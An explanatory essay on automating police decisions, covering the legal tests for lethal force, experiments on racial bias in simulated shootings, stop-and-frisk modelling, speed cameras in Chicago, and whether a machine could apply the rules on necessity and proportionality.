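# Automating Police Decisions and Keeping Human Judgement over Lethal Force

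## Which police decisions are in dispute, and why do the two aims seem to conflict?

Police automation is the use of software and machines to make, or help make, decisions that officers and dispatchers would otherwise make alone. Its supporters argue that it takes slow, biased or mistaken human judgement out of police work. Many people accept that argument for speeding fines and searches of camera footage, but hold that only a person may decide whether the police kill someone. Whether these views are consistent depends on which decisions are at issue, how much a person has to do before a decision counts as human, and what the law requires of whoever fires.

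### From the first alert to the use of force

A police killing usually follows a series of smaller decisions. Somebody detects an event and identifies the people or vehicles in it. A dispatcher ranks the call against others and sends officers. The officers decide whether to stop a person, make an arrest, use force and, rarely, whether to kill. They have discretion over stops and arrests, meaning they can choose whether and how to enforce a rule in a particular case.

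The whole chain of decisions can take only minutes. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case, officer Roberto Felix heard a radio alert about a car with outstanding toll violations on a highway outside Houston. Felix spotted the car, pulled it over and spoke with the driver, Ashtian Barnes, about a missing licence and a smell of marijuana. That took less than two minutes. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and two seconds later fired the first of two shots into the car. Barnes died at the scene.

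In 2026 police use software heavily at the start of this chain and very little at the end. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, American departments use automated plate readers to record passing vehicles, facial recognition to suggest who a person is, and video analysis to flag objects or activity in recorded footage. Vendors and some agencies stress that officers must review and approve what the software produces, but the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson warns of "agentic policing", in which a model identifies the most likely suspect and investigators work backwards to see whether it was right.

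Ranking calls is still mostly human work. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, the police chief Christopher Ramos writes that the model has barely changed since the 1980s, with a person answering the call, setting its priority and dispatching an officer. Pilot programmes have started to automate peripheral parts of that job. In Sparks, Nevada, an AI assistant answers every call to the police non-emergency number and passes possible threats to life to a human dispatcher. Although the caller has chosen the non-emergency line, the assistant makes a ranking decision when it judges whether the call belongs there. It dealt with about 1,500 calls in its first two weeks, a quarter of the non-emergency total, according to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*.

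Software also helps to send the first responder, which in a growing number of cities is a drone. Dallas launched such a programme in May 2026. Police pilots there read incoming emergency calls and choose which ones get a drone. Police1's *Inside Dallas PD’s Drone as First Responder program* includes a case in which a caller reported an angry man waving a gun and the pilot saw that the man was holding a mobile phone. New York's police drones fly themselves to selected priority calls, including alerts from gunshot sensors, as Fernández reports in *Called 911?*

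From the stop onwards, officers make nearly all the decisions. There are exceptions for minor offences. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari list robots that police used in Singapore against smoking in prohibited places and in Tunisia to enforce a pandemic curfew. They found in 2023 that police had only rarely used robots to apply force.

### Degrees of human involvement

People usually describe automation by where a person stands in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. In the Dallas programme, for example, no drone takes off until a pilot has picked the call. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A hypothetical example is a patrol robot that drives itself to a reported break-in and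 follows a suspect, while an officer at a screen can call it back at any moment.

Under full automation, software determines the outcome and no person judges the individual case. The Sparks assistant, which is already in use, does this each time it routes a caller. Dispatchers used their judgement to help write its transfer rules and spent months testing them, but no person judges each call as it comes in.

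These labels suit individual decisions better than whole machines. Isaacs and colleagues point out that an operator may steer a robot by hand for one task, supervise it during another and leave it to patrol alone for a third. A drone could fly itself to a scene but carry a weapon that only a person can fire. For the use of force, the distinction that matters is whether a person or the machine chooses it, though news reports often call both kinds of machine "killer robots".

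A remote-controlled robot is a ground robot or drone with a distant human operator who decides on any use of force. Dallas police used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman in 2016. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human approval. Some existing autonomous weapons are less-lethal, meaning they are designed to stop people without killing them, though less-lethal weapons sometimes kill. *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2014), a report to the UN General Assembly, described a German company's automatic tear-gas system that releases gas if an intruder ignores a warning and moves further into a restricted area. A hypothetical lethal counterpart is a gun on a prison perimeter that fires at anyone who crosses a line.

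Critics often want "meaningful human control", which means a person understands the situation and the system, can change the outcome, and can answer for it. Involving a person in some way may not meet that standard.

### The legal tests for lethal force

Lethal force is force intended or likely to kill or cause very serious injury. The main international standard for its use by police is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials*, which a UN crime congress adopted in 1990. It is not a treaty, but in a 2014 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, described it and an older code of conduct as "widely accepted as authoritative statements of the law".

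Three main requirements limit police use of force: last resort, necessity and proportionality. Last resort means that officers must try non-violent means as far as possible and may use force only if those means fail or hold no promise of success. Necessity concerns whether force is needed and how much. Heyns divides it into three conditions: the officer cannot achieve the objective without potentially lethal force, uses no more force than the objective requires, and uses it against someone who poses an immediate threat, which Heyns measures in "seconds, not hours". Proportionality limits how much force an officer may use, even if the objective requires more. Heyns compares necessity to a ladder of rising force and proportionality to the limit on how far up an officer may climb.

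The ceiling can make force unlawful even when it is necessary. If only a bullet will stop a fleeing thief, for example, shooting is necessary for the arrest but still unlawful, because recovering a stolen purse does not justify taking a life. Principle 9 allows firearms only against grave dangers, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and adds that police may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Teaching material from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) gives a bomber about to detonate a bomb and a hostage-taker about to kill a hostage as cases that would qualify. Officers must also identify themselves and give a clear warning, unless doing so would endanger someone or be pointless.

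The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and the Supreme Court treats a police shooting that stops a person as a seizure. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) arose from a burglary call in Memphis. Officer Elton Hymon found Edward Garner at a backyard fence, was "reasonably sure" that Garner had no weapon, shouted at him to halt, and shot him in the back of the head as he climbed. State law allowed "all the necessary means" to arrest a suspect who fled. The Court ruled that police may not use lethal force to prevent an escape unless it is necessary for that purpose and the officer has probable cause (reasonable grounds in the known facts) to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury.

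*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the test for all force used during stops and arrests. Officers in Charlotte had mistaken a diabetic man's insulin reaction for drunkenness, and he suffered a broken foot during the encounter. The Supreme Court told judges to decide whether the force was "objectively reasonable" from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without using hindsight or considering the officer's motives. Later, in *Barnes v. Felix*, lower courts had considered only the two seconds that Felix spent on the doorsill. The Supreme Court told them to weigh everything relevant that came before as well, but it did not decide whether the shooting was lawful.

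The two standards agree on Garner's case, since both forbid killing an unarmed burglar who endangers nobody. They part in several other places.

The standards differ most on whether an officer must use a less extreme alternative to shooting. Under the Basic Principles, an officer may fire only when less extreme means are insufficient. *Part II*, a text from the US Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers (FLETC), teaches officers that their choice can still be acceptable if hindsight shows another option was better, as long as it "fell within the range of reasonableness". An officer who shoots when a colleague could have talked the suspect down may therefore meet the American standard but not the international one.

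The rules also permit lethal force for different purposes. Under *Garner*, probable cause to believe a suspect has committed a violent crime can justify lethal force if it is necessary to prevent escape, with a warning where feasible. Under the international rule, the justification depends on the danger the person now presents, and a past crime is at most evidence of that danger.

Police decisions before the shooting are also in dispute. Heyns counts precaution as part of the right to life and cites a 1995 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*. Soldiers had killed suspected terrorists in the honest but mistaken belief that a bomb was about to go off. The court excused the mistake but condemned the poor planning and control of the operation. In *Barnes*, the US Supreme Court left open whether creating the danger, for example by jumping onto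 a moving car, counts against an officer. Heyns also places the burden of proof on the state, whereas Barnes's mother had to show that the force was unreasonable.

However, *McCann* excuses honest mistakes much as *Graham* does, and neither standard requires an officer to be right about every fact.

### Three claims that seem to collide

The apparent conflict between automating police decisions and reserving the decision to kill for people comes down to three claims:

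1. Police should automate a decision where human judgement is slower or more error-prone than a machine.
2. A decision to kill requires human judgement.
3. Decisions to kill are among those that officers make fast and sometimes get wrong.

Felix had two seconds, and he fired without being able to see into the car because his head was above the roof. An appeals judge felt bound to rule for him but wrote separately that, on the full facts, the shooting was unreasonable. In Garner's case, Hymon read the scene correctly, and the fault lay in a Tennessee statute that let police shoot a person they believed to be harmless. A machine that followed the statute faithfully could also have shot Garner.

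Together, the claims seem to make killing both a leading candidate for automation and the one thing nobody may automate. The *RoboCop* films of 1987 and 2014 dramatize this tension. In them, a company builds what remains of a badly injured policeman into an armed machine, using the man inside to make automated policing acceptable.

The three sentences are not enough to produce a contradiction. The fact that officers make mistakes does not show that a machine would make fewer, so the case for automation applies to decisions to kill only if some machine actually does better. Speed is valuable here only because a correct decision can come too late to protect anyone, so reaching a wrong decision sooner would be no improvement.

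Even if such a machine existed, the two aims would not conflict if the case for automation covered only some decisions. One natural limit is to decisions that can be corrected. A dispatcher can redirect a misrouted call and a city can refund a fine, but nobody can undo a killing. This limit has support in existing law. In *Garner* the Court called the intrusiveness of lethal force "unmatched" and observed that it also defeats the suspect's and society's interest in having a court determine guilt.

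The two aims would also not conflict if the demand for human judgement rested on accuracy alone. Heyns doubts that autonomous weapons can judge how much force a situation permits, because they have a limited understanding of human intentions and the subtleties of behaviour. By itself, that is a reason to let officers decide for as long as they judge better than machines, and to let machines decide if they become better.

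Heyns also objects that using unmanned systems against striking mineworkers, even with less-lethal weapons, could look like "less than human treatment" and an affront to dignity. This objection holds however accurate the machines become. The two aims therefore conflict only if the case for automation covers every police decision and the demand for human judgement is based on something besides accuracy. Anyone who accepts both has to say what the police should do if a machine would wrongly kill fewer people than officers do.

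## Is human judgement in policing slow and error-prone enough to justify automation?

Supporters of automating police decisions argue first that human judgement is inconsistent. Two officers may treat the same conduct differently, and so may one officer at the start and end of a night shift. Supporters blame fatigue, fear and prejudice, which have no bearing on what the other person did. They say the variation is unfair and the errors do harm. They argue that a machine applies one rule to everyone, and that outsiders can audit both the rule and its results. They conclude that the machine should decide wherever it makes fewer errors than an officer would.

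Supporters of automation have to show that a machine would do better than officers and also say how much error is acceptable, because a machine could err less than officers do and still err too often to use. In *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, Asaro (2016) imagines a computer-controlled police robot to examine racism in policing, and warns that current police performance would be a very low standard for it.

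### Errors in a simulated shooting

A police killing in New York prompted the best-known experiments on this kind of error. In February 1999 four plain-clothes officers searching the Bronx for a rape suspect ordered Amadou Diallo, a 22-year-old West African immigrant, not to move. When Diallo reached into a pocket, the officers thought he was going for a gun and fired 41 shots, but he was unarmed. Correll, Park and colleagues (2002), in *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, wanted to know whether police would have reacted differently to a white man. Nobody can settle that for a single case, so they built a video game that gives a player a similar choice 80 times.

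On each turn of the game, a man appears without warning in a photograph of a park, a station or a street. He holds a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone or a wallet, and the player has 850 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Half the men are Black and half are white, and half of each group are armed. The player loses 20 points for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. These penalties roughly imitate the risks an officer faces.

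The first 40 players, nearly all white students, made mistakes on only 4% of turns, but race affected their speed. They shot armed Black men about 10 milliseconds sooner than armed white men, and took about 11 milliseconds longer to clear an unarmed Black man than an unarmed white one. A second group had a shorter time limit of 630 milliseconds, and race affected their errors instead of their speed. In every 20 turns of each kind, they shot an average of 3.3 unarmed Black men and 2.4 unarmed white men, and failed to shoot 1.5 armed Black men and 2.5 armed white men. These figures exclude six pictures that misled unusually many players. With those pictures included, the difference for unarmed men was not statistically significant.

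Correll and colleagues then separated two possible sources of error: how well players could tell armed men from unarmed ones, and how much evidence they needed before shooting. If H is the share of armed men a player shoots and F the share of unarmed men, then:

- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means players were better at telling guns from other objects, and a c below zero means they leaned towards shooting. Under the shorter time limit, sensitivity (d′) was almost the same for Black and white targets (2.48 and 2.47), but the threshold (c) was −0.24 for Black targets and 0.03 for white ones. Players could tell a gun from a phone about equally well whether the target was Black or white, but they were more ready to shoot Black targets.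 The results do not show whether players needed less certainty to shoot Black men or saw them as more threatening.

This result supports the case for automation, since a programmer can give a machine a single threshold for everyone. But a single threshold is fair only if the machine detects everyone equally well, and Asaro points to automatic taps that fail to register dark-skinned hands.

Screening out bigoted recruits would not necessarily solve the problem either. In a third experiment, players who were more aware that American culture stereotypes Black people as violent showed more bias, but bias was not related to players' own prejudice. In a fourth, 25 Black and 21 white adults in Denver showed equal bias.

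### Police officers at the same task

None of those players was a police officer. *Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) tested 124 Denver officers, 113 officers from 14 states at a training seminar, and 127 Denver civilians on a 100-turn version of the game, again with a time limit of 850 milliseconds.

| Group | Sensitivity (d′): Black / white targets | Threshold (c): Black / white targets |
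|---|---|---|
| Officers from 14 states | 3.42 / 3.43 | 0.014 / 0.009 |
| Denver officers | 3.54 / 3.50 | −0.032 / 0.006 |
| Denver civilians | 3.12 / 3.24 | −0.087 / −0.026 |

Officers were faster and more accurate than civilians. Only the civilians had a statistically significant racial gap in their threshold for shooting, although the Denver officers came close. All three groups showed a similar degree of racial bias in speed. Denver officers, for example, took 16 milliseconds longer to decide not to shoot an unarmed Black man than an unarmed white one. Correll and colleagues conclude that training lets officers override a stereotype before they act on it. The evidence that officers are less biased than civilians is weaker than it appears in the table, because a test across all three groups found no significant difference in the size of the threshold gap. Correll and colleagues also acknowledge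 an earlier experiment by Plant and Peruche, in which 50 Florida officers showed racial bias in their errors at first but lost it with practice.

In a harder version of the test, with the 630-millisecond limit, there was again no racial gap in the threshold for shooting among 31 Denver officers, but there was one among 45 civilians. Both groups leaned towards shooting and made many more mistakes than in the easier version. By the formulas above, a player with the officers' average scores would shoot about 15% of unarmed men, compared with about 32% for a player with the civilians' average scores.

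Training is therefore an alternative to automation for reducing error. Officers who had done more simulated building searches against live actors were somewhat better at telling armed from unarmed men, but classroom and firing-range training were not linked to better performance. The effects of practice can wear off, however. In another experiment, 58 students lost their threshold bias by the second round of play, but it was back when they returned two days later.

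The experiments support the claim about prejudice, at least for untrained people, and show how quickly accuracy falls when players must decide fast. The players faced time pressure but not danger or exhaustion, so the experiments do not test how fear or fatigue affects an officer.

### What the game leaves out

A player in the game sees a still picture and has less than a second to press a button. An officer may be able to step back, take cover, wait or talk, and has often made several choices before any weapon appears. Half the men in the game are armed, far more than an officer would meet on an ordinary patrol, and the scoring rewards players who lean towards shooting. The game also counts every armed man as an imminent danger, whereas an officer has to judge whether the person poses a threat, since someone holding a gun may be about to put it down.

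Records of real shootings have the opposite weakness, because they cover real encounters but cannot isolate the effect of race. Justice Department figures cited by Correll and colleagues show police killing Black suspects at about five times the rate for white suspects, per head of population. Researchers disagree about how much of that gap comes from officers' bias and how much from crime rates or the neighbourhoods where police meet people. *Reverse Racism Effect* (James, James and Vila, 2016) describes the same disagreement. An analysis of Philadelphia shootings found that officers who shot unarmed Black people were more likely to have misperceived a threat than officers who shot other unarmed people. Other studies found that race mattered little once they accounted for violent crime and the seriousness of the offence. In their own simulator experiment, James and colleagues found that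 officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, the reverse of the result in the button-pressing game.

So officers make mistakes under time pressure, but the size and even the direction of racial bias in their decisions to shoot remain uncertain. None of these studies gave a machine the same test.

### A statistical model and New York's street stops

Weapon searches allow a direct comparison between human judgement and automation, because each search shows whether the person had a weapon. Under New York's stop-and-frisk programme, officers briefly detained people on the street and often patted them down. They recorded 2.9 million stops between 2008 and 2012, about 760,000 of them for suspected illegal possession of a weapon. In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) asked how many of the weapons police could have found with far fewer of those stops.

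They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a list of facts into a probability, to about 300,000 weapon stops from 2009 and 2010. The formula used facts an officer could have known beforehand, including the place and time, the person's apparent age, sex, race and build, and the officer's stated reasons for suspicion. They then used the formula to rank 288,158 later stops by the chance of finding a weapon.

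Officers found a weapon in 3% of those later stops. For 43% of the stops, the model estimated the chance of finding one at below 1%. The 6% of stops that the model ranked highest contained half of the weapons. If police had made only those stops, they would have found a weapon in about one in four. To find 90% of the weapons, they would have needed to make the 58% of stops ranked highest.

The model also showed unequal treatment. Officers found weapons on 11% of the white people they stopped but on only 2.5% of the Black people. Much of that difference came from location, since police made a huge number of stops that found nothing in high-crime, mostly Black and Hispanic areas. Goel and colleagues therefore estimated how often stops of Black people would have found weapons if the person had been white and everything else about the stop had been the same. The estimate was 3.8%, higher than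 the actual 2.5%, which suggests that officers stopped Black people on thinner evidence. If police had made only the tenth of stops most likely to find a weapon, the Black share of those stopped would have fallen from 61% to 44%.

Officers could get most of this benefit without a computer. Goel and colleagues reduced the model to a checklist that gives three points for a suspicious object and one each for a suspicious bulge and for sights or sounds of criminal activity. "Furtive movements", one of the vaguer reasons on the police form, earn no points. An officer makes the stop only if the total reaches a threshold set for that area. This finds half the weapons with 8% of the stops.

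These results support using automation to check officers' decisions more than to replace officers. The model learned only from people whom officers had chosen to stop, so it cannot reliably pick suspects out of a crowd. Goel and colleagues therefore propose that an officer first decide whether to make a stop, and that the rule then block it if the odds of finding a weapon are too low. The rule also relies on the officer to report what looks suspicious, and an officer who learns which boxes permit a stop could tick them more freely. Officers might also stop exercising their own judgement once they had a score to follow. The benefit was modest, since about three-quarters of the weapons were knives and only 12% were guns.

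Officers also improved without any software. After court rulings against the programme and the election of a mayor who opposed it, weapon stops in the last four months of 2013 fell by 88% from a year earlier, and the success rate rose from 3% to 11%. The model would have reached 17% with the same number of stops. More than half of the possible gain therefore came as police cut back a practice they had used far too freely.

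One defence of the discarded stops is that they deterred people from carrying weapons even when officers found nothing. Goel and colleagues reply that officers gave suspicion of a weapon as their legal reason, so the natural way to judge the stops is by how likely a weapon was. Later work by some of the same researchers also casts doubt on the wider benefit. In *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing*, Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues found that stops in New York and Nashville fell disproportionately on communities of colour without achieving their public-safety goals. If so, making fewer stops may matter more than choosing them more accurately.

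### Speed cameras and police stops in Chicago

A speed camera replaces the officer at the roadside. *Racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, a 2024 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compared the drivers Chicago's cameras ticketed with those its police stopped.

For a fair comparison, the researchers needed to know who used each road, which can differ greatly from who lives beside it. They used mobile phone location data and estimated travellers' race from the census areas they came from. The University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024) reports that the data covered 46 million trips on a single day in 2020, which the researchers compared with about 650,000 police stops and more than 700,000 camera tickets from 2019. Police reports gave the race of stopped drivers. For camera tickets,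 the researchers inferred race from the neighbourhood where the city sent the ticket.

*Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* (Levinson, 2024) reports that on roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of the camera tickets but made up about 70% of police stops. Where half the drivers were white, white drivers received about half the camera tickets but made up less than 20% of stops. Levinson, who co-wrote the study, concludes that cameras have no racial bias. Nebiyou Tilahun, another co-author, is more cautious in the University of Illinois Chicago's account, *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*. Tilahun does not know why cameras ticketed Black drivers slightly more often than their share of the road would predict, and mentions drivers' ages as one factor the study did not examine.

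The study compares drivers on the same roads, which largely rules out the possibility that police stop more Black drivers only because they patrol Black areas more. But cameras ticket drivers for speeding, whereas more than half of Chicago's police stops in 2023 concerned number plates, registration or equipment. If Black drivers were more likely to have a lapsed registration or a broken light, for instance because they had less money for repairs, part of the gap would come from that and not from officers' choices.

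Records of drivers' race are also imperfect. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* examined drivers whom state patrols in Arizona, Colorado and Texas had stopped more than once, and found that officers had recorded 9% of them as different races at different stops. Most of those drivers appeared as Hispanic in one report and white in another, so such errors probably explain little of a gap as large as the one in Chicago between Black drivers' tickets and stops.

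Other cities may have less to gain from cameras. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* compared speeding stops in ten American cities with measurements of how people drove. Police made disproportionately many stops in neighbourhoods with larger non-white populations in Mesa, Arizona, but in whiter neighbourhoods in Houston. The average disparity across the ten cities was slight, with heavier enforcement in non-white neighbourhoods.

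### Removing the pretext for a stop

Accuracy is one reason to prefer a camera, and Joh (2007) gives another in *Discretionless Policing*, arguing that automated traffic enforcement would take away the legal excuse for many discriminatory stops. American traffic codes are so detailed that an officer can find a reason to stop almost any driver. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), a stop is lawful if the officer has good grounds to believe that the driver broke a traffic rule, even if the officer's real purpose is to find drugs or guns. During the stop, the officer may order people out of the car and, with enough suspicion, search it. Bell and Rushin (2025), in *Limits on Traffic Stops*, describe officers as still having this broad power.

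Joh's alternative uses wireless devices in cars and along the road. The car would transmit its speed, location and any registration or mechanical problem, and a computer would issue the ticket. The driver could not plead with a sympathetic officer, but police would also lose a pretext for looking inside the car. Even if the computer made as many mistakes about speeding as a person does, a driver who received a wrong ticket could dispute it without having faced an armed officer.

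Besides making fines fairer, automation can avoid some traffic stops that might turn deadly. The stop that ended in Ashtian Barnes's death began over unpaid tolls, which an authority can pursue by post.

Joh says that automated traffic enforcement must be part of a policy that reduces or ends traffic enforcement by officers. If a city automates detection but still sends an officer after each violation, police have more grounds for stops than before. Cameras also leave some dangerous drivers on the road. *Speeding into the Future*, in the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law, points out that a drunk or reckless driver may not notice or care about a camera. It also raises concerns about privacy and about governments' financial incentives to issue tickets. Joh does not expect technology to end other abuses of discretion, such as those in street stops.

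### An unbiased machine in the same neighbourhoods

Asaro also sees a problem with where police are likely to send the robot. It could follow its rules perfectly and treat each person alike, yet spend most of its time in poor and minority neighbourhoods because police used past data to decide where to send it. It would then make more arrests there, which would seem to justify sending it back.

This can happen without a prejudiced officer or a faulty sensor. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but police have always sent 60% of their patrols to the first. If each patrol finds crime at the same rate in both, the first district will supply 60% of recorded offences. Software that allocates patrols in proportion to those records will send 60% there again next year, and nobody will be able to tell from the records that the districts have equal amounts of crime. If the software sends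 every spare patrol to the district with more recorded crime, the imbalance will grow.

Missing records can also distort forecasts. *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing* removes records from Chicago's crime data and traces how this changes predictions of where crime will occur. It uses the city as a demonstration and draws no firm conclusions about policing there, partly because the published data were already incomplete.

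Defenders of automation reply that human discretion is usually worse. An essay in the newsletter Slow Boring accepts that algorithms can be biased but argues that limiting discretion generally leads to fairer results. It cites American pandemic loans, where Black-owned businesses did better with algorithmic lenders than with traditional banks. This evidence is about lending, which doesn't involve policing decisions such as which streets to patrol.

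A stronger reply is that the feedback depends on what the software measures. The New York model used the proportion of stops that found a weapon, not the number of weapons found, so making more stops in a neighbourhood did not by itself make it look more dangerous. The checklist set higher thresholds in high-crime, mostly minority areas because officers there had made so many stops that found nothing. A speed camera likewise checks every passing car, whether or not the driver looks suspicious, though officials still decide where to put it.

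The objection about deployment therefore applies to particular uses of data, not to every automated decision. It still weakens the claim that a machine is fair because it applies one rule to everyone. An auditor has to examine where police deploy the machine as well as what it does there.

### The value of inefficient enforcement

Even a perfectly accurate and fairly deployed machine might enforce the law too completely. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) observes that for some offences, software can already detect the violation, identify the offender and impose the penalty. It argues that governments should deliberately preserve some inefficiency, because people are better at ethical judgement in context and because slow, patchy enforcement protects the public from having every law perfectly enforced.

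The argument is persuasive because police have never enforced every rule. Joh describes discretion as the gap between full enforcement and what the police can achieve with their time, staff and money. A legislature that expects officers to catch one speeding driver in a hundred may set a fine high enough to deter the other 99. If cameras catch all 100, the same fine becomes far harsher than the legislature intended. The stakes are higher for arrests. Joh cites *Atwater v. City of Lago Vista* (2001), in which the Supreme Court allowed an officer to arrest someone for a very minor offence where a ticket would have been enough. A machine that used that power whenever the law allowed would jail large numbers of drivers for minor offences.

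Supporters of automation can answer that lawmakers can write leniency into the rule. They can lower the fine, ignore the first few miles per hour over the limit, send a warning for a first offence and have a person hear appeals. A published allowance applies to every driver, so leniency no longer depends on which officer makes the stop. The Chicago figures give some reason to doubt that officers show leniency evenly.

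This answer works well for common situations that lawmakers can foresee, but less well for unusual ones. A driver rushing an injured child to hospital needs someone to recognise the emergency, even if no rule mentions it. If the driver is only fined, that can happen weeks later on appeal. An arrest or use of force does its harm immediately, so the answer is much weaker in those cases.

### From stops and fines to killings

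Most of this evidence concerns stops and fines, and the strongest comparisons of police judgement with a rule or a machine come from weapon searches and speeding tickets. The shooting game is about lethal force, but it compares officers with civilians rather than with a rule or a machine.

Extending the New York method to police shootings would be difficult. Each weapon stop showed whether the officer's suspicion was right. A shooting may reveal whether the dead person had a gun, but not whether that person would have used it or surrendered a few seconds later. Encounters in which an officer held fire matter just as much for the comparison, but police may never record them as decisions about lethal force. A model trained only on shootings would lack data on these encounters, just as a model trained only on stops would lack data on the people officers chose not to stop.

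The acceptable balance of errors is also different. The New York rule could leave half the weapons on the street and still count as a success, because it spared so many people a pointless search. In a decision to shoot, one error kills someone harmless and the other may let someone dangerous kill an officer or a bystander. The designers of the game set penalties of 20 points for the first and 40 for the second. Anyone who programmed a machine to make the real decision would also have to weigh these errors against each other, before knowing anything about the people involved.

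## Could a machine apply the rules on lethal force?

Before a machine could use lethal force, somebody would have to decide how to weigh a wrongful shooting against failing to stop an attacker, and make many other choices like it. Officers make such choices on the spot, often without noticing, but a programmer has to make them in advance, even when automating a rule as simple as a speed limit.

### A speed limit in code

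In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They all used the same list of speed limits and the same speed data from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during a commute. One group had to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

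According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, some programs issued no tickets for the drive, which lasted about an hour, while at the other extreme one program issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

A made-up example shows how the totals can differ so much. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver spends ten minutes slightly over the limit. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets, while a program that treats the ten minutes as a single offence issues one. A program that ignores the first five miles per hour over the limit issues none. All three measure the speed correctly but differ in what they count as one offence and how much speeding they tolerate. These differences hardly matter when an officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket. Some tolerance also made practical sense, because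 the car went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit.

Afterwards the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all said no except one, who would have agreed if she could write in an exemption for herself.

The experiment shows that a programmer ends up making law if nobody with the authority to do so has made these choices first. It doesn't establish that speed limits are too hard to automate, because the students had no legal training and a city that buys speed cameras can have its lawyers settle these questions once for every driver. Shay and colleagues also doubted that software could enforce laws that depend on a person's culpability, which is very hard to detect automatically.

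Even a wealthy organisation with plenty of time can struggle to automate a clear rule. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) examines Major League Baseball's attempt to automate the strike zone, the area over home plate where a pitch counts as a strike. The rulebook defines the zone by the batter's shoulders, trousers and knees. The league began testing an automated system in 2019 and took seven years to settle how to use it. In the 2025 major-league trials, the system enforced a different zone from the rulebook's. Umpires had never applied the written rule exactly, and the league also had to consider what was technically feasible and what players and fans would accept.

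### A man with a knife

The rules on lethal force are much less precise than a speed limit. *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (Asaro, 2016) uses the term "deadly design problem" for the question of how to design encounters in which a robot might use violent or lethal force, or whether to rule out such force. Asaro accepts that a robot might learn to recognise gestures such as raised hands, but considers the existing legal guidelines on force harder to implement. Asaro calls on researchers to stop designing robots that use violence against people.

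A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty. Police receive a call about a man with a knife outside a row of shops. When they arrive, he is standing on the pavement, holding the knife in his right hand with the blade pointing down. The nearest person is a shopkeeper in a doorway six metres away. An officer shouts at him to drop the knife, and the man does not answer. A machine in the officer's place would have to apply the tests of necessity, proportionality and last resort.

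**The object.** Recognising the knife is the easiest part. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) notes that governments and companies already market video software they say can identify weapons. Engineers can measure how often it is wrong, for instance in poor light or when a hand hides the blade, because people can check afterwards what the man was holding. But a knife alone does not make someone a threat. The man may be a cook on a cigarette break, and protesters sometimes carry mock weapons to make a point.

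A machine can measure the six metres between the man and the shopkeeper more exactly than an officer can, but the man's running speed is an estimate. At four metres a second, he would reach the shopkeeper in a second and a half. How close he may come before the machine fires depends on a judgement about how much risk the shopkeeper should bear.

The machine also has to measure distance from the right person. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) describes self-defence through three roles: the threat, the protector and the person protected. An officer who fires in self-defence is both the protector and the person protected. A robot has no life to lose, so it could fire only to protect someone else, and the relevant distance is between the man and the shopkeeper.

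**Intent.** Shooting is necessary only if the man is about to attack. Cameras and microphones can record his posture, gaze, movements and voice, but the system must predict from these whether he is about to attack. Human Rights Watch argues that machines may fail to combine such cues, and that officers judge intentions better because they can relate to another human being. It adds that a system without emotions could not predict other people's emotions.

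That last argument is weak, because predicting behaviour requires reliable patterns but not necessarily shared feelings. Officers also misread people, as the Charlotte officers in *Graham v. Connor* did when they mistook a man's insulin reaction for drunkenness.

A stronger point is that the machine may change the behaviour it has to interpret. Human Rights Watch suggests that a person facing an armed robot might not know how to act, and might show fear that the robot misclassifies as a threat. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* predicts that people who neither use robots nor know much about them will be the most likely to feel threatened by one. Even surrender could be ambiguous if the man raises his hands while still holding the knife.

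The man may be silent because he is refusing to obey, or because he is deaf, wearing earphones, unable to understand the language or in a mental health crisis. A machine could check some of these possibilities by making a loud noise and seeing whether he turns, or by showing the command in writing and sign language on a screen. If he is deaf, he has not yet had the clear warning that the UN's Basic Principles normally require.

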